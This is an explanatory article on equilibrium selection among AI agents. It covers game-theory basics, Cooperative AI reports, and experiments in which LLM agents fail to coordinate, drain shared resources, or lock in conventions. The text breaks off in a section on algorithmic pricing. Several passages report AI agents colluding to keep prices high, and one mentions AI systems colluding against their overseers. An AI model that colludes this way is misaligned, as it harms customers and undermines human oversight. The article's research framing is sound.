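# Equilibrium selection and bad equilibria among AI agents in Cooperative AI research

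## What equilibrium selection is and how two reports frame it

Equilibrium selection is the problem in game theory of determining which of several stable patterns of behaviour a group of decision-makers will settle into, and which they should. Economists have long studied it in people and firms. It now matters for artificial intelligence because AI agents increasingly deal with one another. These agents are software systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, and each carries out tasks on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The field of Cooperative AI, which studies how AI can help people and machines reach arrangements that leave them jointly better off, has taken up the problem.

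In game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. Payoffs are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each agent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

The definition of an equilibrium covers only changes that one agent makes alone. To judge whether the agents could all do better by changing together, economists ask whether the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse. Some equilibria are not. Pareto optimality is also a weak standard, because an outcome in which one agent takes everything can meet it, and because it ignores effects on anyone outside the game.

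AI researchers could set equilibrium selection aside for years because much of their best-known work concerned two-player zero-sum games such as chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Playing an equilibrium strategy is sound advice in those games because it guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, and because if there are several equilibria, the players can each choose a strategy from a different one and still be in equilibrium. Neither property generally holds in games where the players' interests partly agree.

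### The Stag Hunt

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag, which they can only catch together, and hare, which either can catch alone. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
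| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Each hunter's best reply is to match the other's choice. If the other hunts stag, hunting stag yields 1 and hunting hare yields 0, and if the other hunts hare, hunting hare yields 0 and hunting stag yields −1.2. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium. An agent that knows only to play an equilibrium strategy could still choose either action, because each belongs to one of the equilibria.

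A hunter's best choice depends on what it expects the other hunter to do. Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. The expected payoff from stag is then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2) = 2.2*p* − 1.2, and the payoff from hare is 0. Stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. A hunter with no idea what the other will do, who puts the odds at 50/50, expects −0.1 from stag and does better with hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant because it is the safer one to aim for when a player is uncertain about the other. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players choose the best reply to a 50/50 guess about the other's action.

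Risk dominance depends on the size of the losses as well as the ranking of the outcomes. If a lone stag hunter lost 0.8 instead of 1.2, both players would still rank the four outcomes the same way, but the threshold would drop to about 44% and stag would become the risk-dominant choice. The threshold is higher in the version of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025). There, each hunter gets 4 for a joint stag hunt, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting stag alone, so a hunter needs to be more than 75% sure of the other before stag is worth the risk.

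The same threshold matters for agents that learn by trial and error without reasoning about probabilities. Suppose a large population plays Dafoe and colleagues' version in random pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common. If fewer than about 55% of the agents start out hunting stag, the stag hunters earn less than the hare hunters and become rarer, until the population settles on hunting hare, the equilibrium that every agent likes less.

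### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

Poor outcomes do not always come from a failure of selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, probably the best-known game in the social sciences, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

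In this Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. Two players who meet once therefore have no equilibria to choose between, however well they understand each other. To get a better result, someone has to change the game, for instance by making promises binding. Critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that if the Prisoner's Dilemma were the model for problems of cooperation, those problems would have no solution, so the Stag Hunt is often the better model.

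Repetition is one way of changing the game. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction is called the discount factor, and it can also represent the probability of another round. Suppose also that both players use permanent punishment, which means they cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 1.5 once and 0 from then on. Cooperation holds if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, which means δ must be at least 1/3. This condition is easy to meet, because if δ is the probability of another round, a value of 1/3 means the game lasts only one and a half rounds on average.

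Permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the players are. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but introduces a selection problem, because the players now have a good equilibrium and a bad one and must somehow end up on the same one. If players can choose only between these two strategies, the repeated game has the structure of a Stag Hunt. At δ = 0.4, a player needs to be more than 75% confident that the other is a conditional cooperator before cooperating is worthwhile. The required confidence falls to 50% only at δ = 1/2. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium, but permanent defection is risk-dominant.

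The repeated game has many more equilibria than these two. The folk theorem states that if players are patient enough, almost any feasible pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure on its own. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, there are equilibria in which the players cooperate in nearly every round, in half of them or in hardly any.

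Some of these equilibria rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Game theorists therefore often require subgame perfection, which means that each player's strategy must still be a best reply after any history of play, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) is not subgame perfect in general, as the Stanford entry points out, although Dafoe and colleagues offer it as an example of a strategy that supports cooperation in this stricter sense. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, copying leads them into alternating defections, and with the payoffs above the injured player would do better to overlook the lapse whenever δ is greater than 1/3. Permanent punishment is subgame perfect, since mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, but players who use it never recover from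 a mistake.

### What the two reports contribute

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company DeepMind, wrote the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They argued that machine learning had paid too much attention to pure rivalry. By their rough count, 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) went to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. Yet two players with two actions each can face 144 distinct games, counted by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest.

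They also separated Cooperative AI from alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its principal intends. They called alignment a "vertical" problem between a principal and a machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" one between principals. The distinction matters here because two perfectly obedient agents can still both hunt hare in a stag hunt.

The agenda names four capabilities that agents need to cooperate: understanding (predicting the consequences of actions and the behaviour of others), communication, commitment (making promises or threats credible) and institutions (the norms and rules that structure behaviour). Dafoe and colleagues note that one can read institutions as a form of equilibrium selection. They also see the problem as urgent because cooperation relies on vocabularies, precedents and protocols that earlier participants have established. Early AI systems may set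 these for later ones, and "we do not want to unintentionally lock in sub-optimal equilibria". Their analysis suggests why a lock-in would be hard to undo. Agents that already cooperate can see from experience that it benefits them, whereas agents in a worse equilibrium must imagine the better one together or find it by chance.

The second report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on failures rather than capabilities. It aims to catalogue the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong even when each agent would be acceptable by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in the field, published it, and three of the report's 44 authors had also worked on the 2020 agenda. The report sorts failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether their objectives are identical, partly in conflict or completely opposed.

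- **Miscoordination** occurs when cooperation is wanted and the agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. The standard is strict: agents must have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that both want the same prize, which only one can win, do not qualify.
- **Conflict** is any outcome short of Pareto-optimality in a mixed-motive game, meaning one in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. The term therefore covers an overfished lake as well as a war.
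- **Collusion** is cooperation that we do not want, typically at the expense of a third party. Hammond and colleagues do not require intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple pricing algorithm.

When objectives are completely opposed there is no failure of cooperation to speak of, since neither side can gain except at the other's cost.

They also list seven risk factors that can cause these failure modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that appear only in the group as a whole) and multi-agent security. Researchers have continued to use these lists. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model agents in simulated markets, draws on both, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the risk factors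 in its category for multi-agent hazards.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems become better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. This is plausible because agents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. They make no such forecast for conflict and collusion, which greater capability may worsen because the agents' own objectives work against the outcome we want. In early 2025 this was largely a judgement about the future. Only three of the report's thirteen case studies are historical examples, and the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged.

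### Three different things that can go wrong

The taxonomy sorts failures by what the agents want and what we want from them, but not by whether the agents have reached an equilibrium. A different division is more useful for that distinction.

**Agents may play parts of different equilibria.** In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs, the driver who goes straight gets 1.5 and the one who swerves gets 0.5, while a collision leaves both with 0. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves. Both are Pareto-optimal, but the drivers disagree about which is better, so they face a small bargaining problem. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and crash. The crash is not an equilibrium, since either driver would have gained by swerving. Hammond and colleagues would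 class it as conflict, whereas two cars that meet head-on because one keeps left and the other keeps right are a case of miscoordination.

**Agents may coordinate on an equilibrium that is bad for all of them.** In a stag hunt, two hunters who both settle for hare have coordinated, but both would do better hunting stag together. Neither can improve the outcome alone, so better individual decision-making does not help, and a remedy has to change both hunters' choices at once. The case is also hard to classify in the taxonomy. It counts as conflict on the strict definitions because the hunters' preferences are not identical (if only one of them hunts stag, each would rather it were the other), although they agree about which equilibrium is best.

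**Agents may reach an equilibrium that suits them and harms outsiders.** Suppose again that two players face the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but "cooperate" now means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting the competitor. The same calculation applies, so high prices last if δ is at least 1/3. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no explicit agreement. The sellers benefit at the expense of customers, whose losses are not included in the payoff table. The agents have no reason to leave this equilibrium, and making them better at cooperating makes things worse. Dafoe and colleagues had already listed collusion among the potential downsides of their own programme.

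Hammond and colleagues concede in a footnote that both "selecting" and "right" are open to dispute in the phrase "selecting the right equilibrium". Theorists disagree about which equilibrium is right even in simple games. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the notion of risk dominance, held in 1988 that rational players of the Stag Hunt should choose the equilibrium that gives both of them a higher payoff, but by 1995 Harsanyi had adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead. "Selecting" is doubtful because an agent built on a language model does not ordinarily list the equilibria of a situation and pick one. Its behaviour comes from its training and instructions, and it may not be at an equilibrium at all. Hammond and colleagues reply that their concern does not depend on the game-theoretic picture, since a strategic situation can have several valid outcomes and it is hard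 to ensure that agents reach one of the kind we want. An experimenter can record which outcome a group of agents reached, and who was worse off for it, without first showing that the agents chose it.

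## When separately built agents play different equilibria

Agents are most likely to play parts of different equilibria, like the drivers who crash in Chicken, when they have not learned to play with each other. This happens when different developers build them, or when one developer builds them at different times. Researchers look for the problem by comparing how well an agent performs in self-play, where it meets copies of itself or partners it trained with, and in cross-play, where it meets partners that trained separately. A large drop in performance from self-play to cross-play suggests that the agents have learned incompatible conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. A language is an example, since two English speakers or two French speakers can work together, but an English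 speaker and a French speaker may struggle.

### Agents with the same goal

Hammond and colleagues ran a driving experiment to show that agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate. They tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision turned simulated road scenes into text, and each tuned model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. In every scene, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road, and a run counted as a failure if the two cars' moves blocked it. The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair of untuned GPT-3.5 models.

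The models are long out of date, and the set-up was bound to produce a clash because the experimenters taught the two drivers opposite rules and gave them no chance to agree on one. We therefore can't use the failure rate to estimate how often real vehicles would block an ambulance, and Hammond and colleagues caution that real cases involve complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment is more useful for showing that testing each agent alone would miss the fault, since both drivers followed their own rules correctly. The untuned models mostly cleared the road without anyone having arranged it. Common training had given them compatible habits, which specialisation then removed.

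### Agents whose principals want different things

When principals have different interests, it helps to treat them as the players in a game. Each principal chooses an agent to deploy, and its payoff depends on what the deployed agents then do. Ideally, the agents would be in equilibrium, meaning that no principal could gain by replacing its own agent. They would also do well by some welfare function, which scores outcomes for the whole group, for example by adding up the payoffs.

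Developers who agree on a welfare function can still train agents that play different equilibria, because a long interaction has very many equilibria (by the folk theorem) and several can score equally well. Suppose two companies each train agents to play repeated Chicken fairly. Both companies' agents learn to take turns, but in the first company's arrangement player 1 goes straight in odd rounds, and in the second company's player 2 does. The two arrangements are equally fair. If an agent from the first company is player 1 and an agent from the second is player 2, they crash in every odd round. They do even worse if each treats the crash as a breach of the arrangement and punishes it.

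One objection is that principals who can coordinate closely enough to choose matching agents could deploy a single shared agent instead. That would solve the problem, but it is unclear whether rivals would agree to it, and there are reasons to want several agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure. The model also allows weaker agreements, in which principals who cannot agree on an entire agent might still agree on the bargaining procedure their agents will use when the stakes are highest.

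Developers may also need to agree on how their agents form beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target does better by giving in only if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be genuine. If the threatener believes the target's estimate is 30% when it is really 10%, the threatener commits to the threat, the target refuses, and both get the outcome they least wanted. This could not happen if they shared an estimate, because at 30% the target would give in, and at 10% the threatener would not commit to the threat.

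### Disagreement about what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where principals disagree about the welfare function. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the principals rank differently. Its simplest example is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

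| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria. The players could also let a coin that both can see decide between them. This is a correlated equilibrium, one in which agents condition their actions on a signal and none gains by ignoring it. Let *q* be the probability that the coin sends them to Bach. The row player then expects 2 + 2*q* and the column player 2 − *q*, and three well-established welfare functions give three different answers:

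- The sum of the payoffs is 4 + *q*, which is highest when *q* = 1, so they should always choose Bach.
- The worse-off player gets 2 − *q*, which is highest when *q* = 0, so they should always choose Stravinsky.
- The product of the payoffs is 4 + 2*q* − 2*q*², which is highest when *q* = 1/2. They should toss a fair coin, worth 3 to the row player and 1.5 to the column player.

The difficulty comes from the asymmetry. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a fair coin would give each player 2.5 on average, and every impartial welfare function (one that ignores which player gets which payoff) would select the coin flip. Impartial welfare functions can also rule out some equilibria in asymmetric games, though they can't always narrow the choice to one. For example, none ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10).

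Agents can fail to coordinate even when neither principal is selfish. Suppose the row player's principal cares most about whoever is worse off and builds an agent that chooses Stravinsky, giving up 2 points. The column player's principal wants the largest total and builds an agent that chooses Bach, giving up 1. Both players get nothing because their agents' choices don't match, even though each agent was built to give up points for fairness or the common good.

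Stastny and colleagues tested the argument on small reinforcement-learning agents, so their results are dated by the standards of current AI. They used two algorithms known to produce cooperation. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent considers how its behaviour changes what the other learns. The second algorithm, a variant of tit-for-tat, learns a policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and switches to a punishment policy if it detects defection. Two of the four environments, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, had a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones. The other two environments were bargaining problems: the repeated concert game above and a new version of the Coin Game in which full cooperation favours one player.

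In the first two environments, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the bargaining problems, performance in cross-play fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. A pair received the full score if it did as well as possible under any of the welfare functions in use, so the choice of fairness standard for scoring cannot explain the sharp fall.

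The failures had two sources. Although LOLA agents were never given a welfare function, separate training runs settled on different equilibria of the concert game. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a more equal split for defection and punished it. To address these failures, Stastny and colleagues proposed an agent that can switch between several notions of fairness.

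### Focal points and language models

Language models might coordinate better than these agents because they have all learned from large amounts of human writing. People often coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, many people say 1, 50 or 100 when asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, although matching on any other number would have the same payoff.

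Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that other researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options. Participants picked one freely, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match a partner's choice. The main measure was the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would score about 1, and the maximum with five options is 5.

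When told just to pick an option, models agreed with one another more than people did, largely because people followed their own varied tastes. When told to guess a partner's choice or to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people guessing a partner's choice chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

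Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models and found no clear improvement with more reasoning. When the larger model reasoned for longer, it often chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. These results make sense if the difficulty is knowing what a partner will notice, because extra thought can turn up more reasons for choosing an option without revealing which reason the partner will act on. For example, when GPT-oss-120B was told to think like someone from Nottingham and used high reasoning effort, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league.

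That instruction did raise the models' overall scores to human levels or above, but models that coordinate well with each other can still coordinate less well with people. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from people and GPT-oss-120B on the Nottingham coordination task, the score was 0.87 lower than for people alone without the cultural instruction, and 0.49 lower with it. Models from the same family also matched each other more often than a mixed group did, as one would expect if different answers stand out to different families.

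### Pairing models from different developers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired models from different developers without first teaching them conflicting rules. In their Cat and Dog game, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

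"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, and either earns 10 if both players use it. If Bob always guesses and reads the light as Alice intends with probability *p*, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. This beats removing the wall only if *p* exceeds 75%, so Alice should remove the wall when they haven't agreed on a convention in advance.

The pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5, although their instructions were to aim for compatibility with independent partners. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but turned the light on for a cat anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "dog" to be the light's natural meaning. Gemini's habit was consistent enough to work with another copy of itself, but GPT-5.2's was not. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made things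 worse. As Alice, it then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

### When copies must match and when they must differ

Copies of one model have an obvious advantage when they need to make the same choice, but some tasks require agents to choose differently, such as when two robots should search different rooms. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of task in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* by running 13 models through about 53,000 games. Each model played only copies of itself, knew it was doing so, and could neither communicate nor learn from earlier rounds.

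The "Nash" in the title is the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the one with the lowest joint payoff among those where all players use the same strategy. Sinishaw and colleagues scored each pair 0 for doing as well as that equilibrium, 1 for the best possible joint outcome and −1 for the worst. In a concert game with equilibria worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), the worst symmetric equilibrium has each player choosing its favourite at random 60% of the time, for an expected payoff of 1.2 each. Two copies that both choose the first concert get a perfect score and so "beat Nash", although they are playing a Nash equilibrium themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a positive score does mean that the agents were not playing an equilibrium.

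Most models scored above zero in games that reward matching. In games that reward choosing different actions, several open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The same tendencies that lead two copies to the same answer hurt their scores when the answers need to differ. The two frontier models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game. They must have had some way to tell their roles apart, because identical agents with identical information could do no better than choose at random. The experimenters queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough to distinguish them.

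The results were weaker in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran the open-weight models in two teams of two or three agents. When the agents had three actions to choose from, most of the models scored below zero in nearly every type of game. The frontier models were left out of these tests because of cost, so it is not known whether their success extends beyond pairs.

### Does greater capability solve the problem?

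The experiments above are relevant to the forecast by Hammond and colleagues that greater capability will reduce miscoordination but may worsen conflict. Most of these experiments did not let agents communicate, so they test the cases that Hammond and colleagues consider hardest to fix, where speed, cost or privacy prevents communication.

Those cases give mixed evidence on whether more capable models do better. In Sinishaw and colleagues' study, frontier models far outperformed small ones at taking different roles, although size made little difference among the open-weight models. In Hayler and colleagues' game, Qwen3-14B found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A capable agent may be better at recognising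 that no convention exists and playing safe, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone which arbitrary convention a stranger has adopted.

Communication does not reliably prevent miscoordination either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model the shared goal of maximising the group's revenue and let them exchange information without penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the output of perfect play, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and across eight models general capability had almost no correlation with performance. o3 reached 95% when software automatically answered every request for information, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, so the main fault was that its copies did not share what they knew. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents told each other their plans but then failed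 to keep their commitments or anticipate what their partners would do. Since the agents in both studies had a common language and a common task, the forecast that capability will cure miscoordination looks too optimistic.

The evidence fits the prediction about conflict somewhat better, but greater capability does not have a consistent effect there either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less than other models in games where each player gains by leaving the others to fund a common good. Aharon and colleagues found the opposite tendency in a bargaining game where two players divide discs on a board and both lose points over any disc they both claim. Human partners averaged a payoff of about 19 with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-oss model and 32 with the 120-billion-parameter one, and the larger model's own payoff was no lower. Pairing different models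 can also help. In negotiations between agents with strongly conflicting goals, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 80% of the possible joint gains, compared with 64% and 68% when each negotiated with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible.

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. Success at coordination games varied little between models, from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. The nine frontier models played once per condition and only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat,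 so these figures do not show how they would behave with each other.

Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini but rising from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Two agents that cooperate today could therefore stop cooperating after one principal installs a routine upgrade.

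## When agents settle together on a harmful equilibrium

Agents that coordinate can still settle on an equilibrium that harms them or others. Depleted stocks and high prices can result from such an equilibrium, but also from agents learning badly or from prompts that pushed them in that direction. To tell these cases apart, we need to work out what one agent would earn by changing its behaviour while the others kept to their strategies, including any punishment those strategies involve.

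### Over-using a shared resource

Over-use of a renewable resource compounds because a depleted stock produces less new growth. In GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the stock holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles each round up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely, because the 50 units they leave grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, the stock is down to 80 at the start of the second round and 40 at the start of the third, when they try to take 60 and wipe it out. An agent that takes two extra units keeps both, while the whole group shares the lost growth.

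*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim tests sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting. In a successor to GovSim, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write and vote on their own rules. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the fishery could not feed everyone, this advantage disappeared, and the agents proposed rules that would have saved the group but voted them down.

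These results could reflect either mistakes or an equilibrium. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) went further towards separating the two. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 acted as households that generated electricity by day and drew on a shared reserve at night. Each household's goal was to maintain its own supply throughout the run, and they could not communicate. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. In the scarcest condition, the households together needed 11 kWh per round, but the reserve regained only 9.2 kWh when it contained 30 kWh, and 5.1 kWh when it contained 10. If they kept drawing 11 kWh, the shortfall would grow from 1.8 to 5.9 kWh per round as the reserve fell from 30 to 10 kWh.

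The households could have preserved the reserve by reducing their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus, but they emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort. The same models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover demand. Higher reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then computed an approximate equilibrium for self-interested households. If each household values supply in the next round at 95% of supply now, the equilibrium preserves the reserve, but at 90% it drains the reserve about as badly as Grok did. Draining the reserve can therefore be an equilibrium for impatient households, but the agents were not told to be impatient. More likely, they failed to pursue their own long-term goal, either because they planned poorly or because they misunderstood how the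 reserve refills. The calculation covered only simple strategies, so it does not rule out a bad equilibrium among patient households.

Some shared resources recover fully each round but can serve only a few users at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents decide independently whether to use a resource with room for two. An agent scored 1 for using the resource when there was room or staying away when there was not, and −1 otherwise. More than two agents chose to use it in 72.5% of rounds with larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If every agent had tossed a coin, the figure would have been about 31%. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the difference between the larger and smaller models.

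Tossing coins is a useful safety benchmark, but it is not an equilibrium. If the other three agents toss coins, going wins half the time and staying away wins one time in eight, so each agent would gain by going more often. In the single-round equilibrium where all four behave alike, each goes about 65% of the time. Overloads then occur about 57% of the time, and every agent scores slightly worse on average than if all four had tossed coins. The smaller models' overload rate is close to this, so self-interest is enough to explain it.

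The game also has equilibria in which exactly three agents go and always overload the resource. None of the three gains by staying away, because the resource would then no longer be overloaded and staying away would be the losing choice. We therefore can't tell from the larger models' overload rate whether they were making mistakes or were close to an even worse equilibrium.

### Conventions that lock in

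Dafoe and colleagues' concern about locking in poor conventions raises the questions of how a group comes to share a convention and what it would take to change it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied both with groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their last five interactions, but their prompts did not mention a wider group.

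Most early attempts to match failed. In a simpler version with two letters, agents nearly always repeated their choice after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. A letter that became more common therefore produced more matches and attracted more users, until the whole group used it. For three of the four models, groups settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Any shared letter is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone loses 50 points instead of gaining 100.

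Groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents did not. With no history of interactions, Llama 3.1 70B chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, the share choosing M had risen to 56.3%, because agents that had failed with both letters were more likely to return to M than to Q. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas one that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Later interactions amplified this small difference into a strong group preference. Testing single agents without any history would not have revealed this preference.

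Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention held by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. It took more committed agents to overturn the letter a group favoured than to overturn the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

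An agent that played the best reply to the whole group would switch only when more than half of its partners used the other letter. The much lower thresholds suggest that agents were instead reacting to a few recent failures, which would let a small number of hostile agents change a convention that everyone else benefits from. The low thresholds also show that a pattern that is stable in theory may not be stable among language models. The experiment does not show a harmful lock-in, since all the letters were equally good, and its models date from 2023 and 2024. But a group could come to favour a worse convention in the same way, and a threshold as high as 67% would make that convention hard to escape.

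### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Collusion benefits the agents and harms others. Hammond and colleagues are concerned about collusion in markets and about AI systems that could collude against the people overseeing them. Most of the evidence comes from pricing, where economists studied simpler algorithms before language models became available.

The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, later used essentially the same market, and its demand formula shows how much a seller can gain by undercutting the other. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they competed only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.47, and each would earn 22.3. If both charge the monopoly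 price of 1.92, each earns 33.8. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns 41.2.

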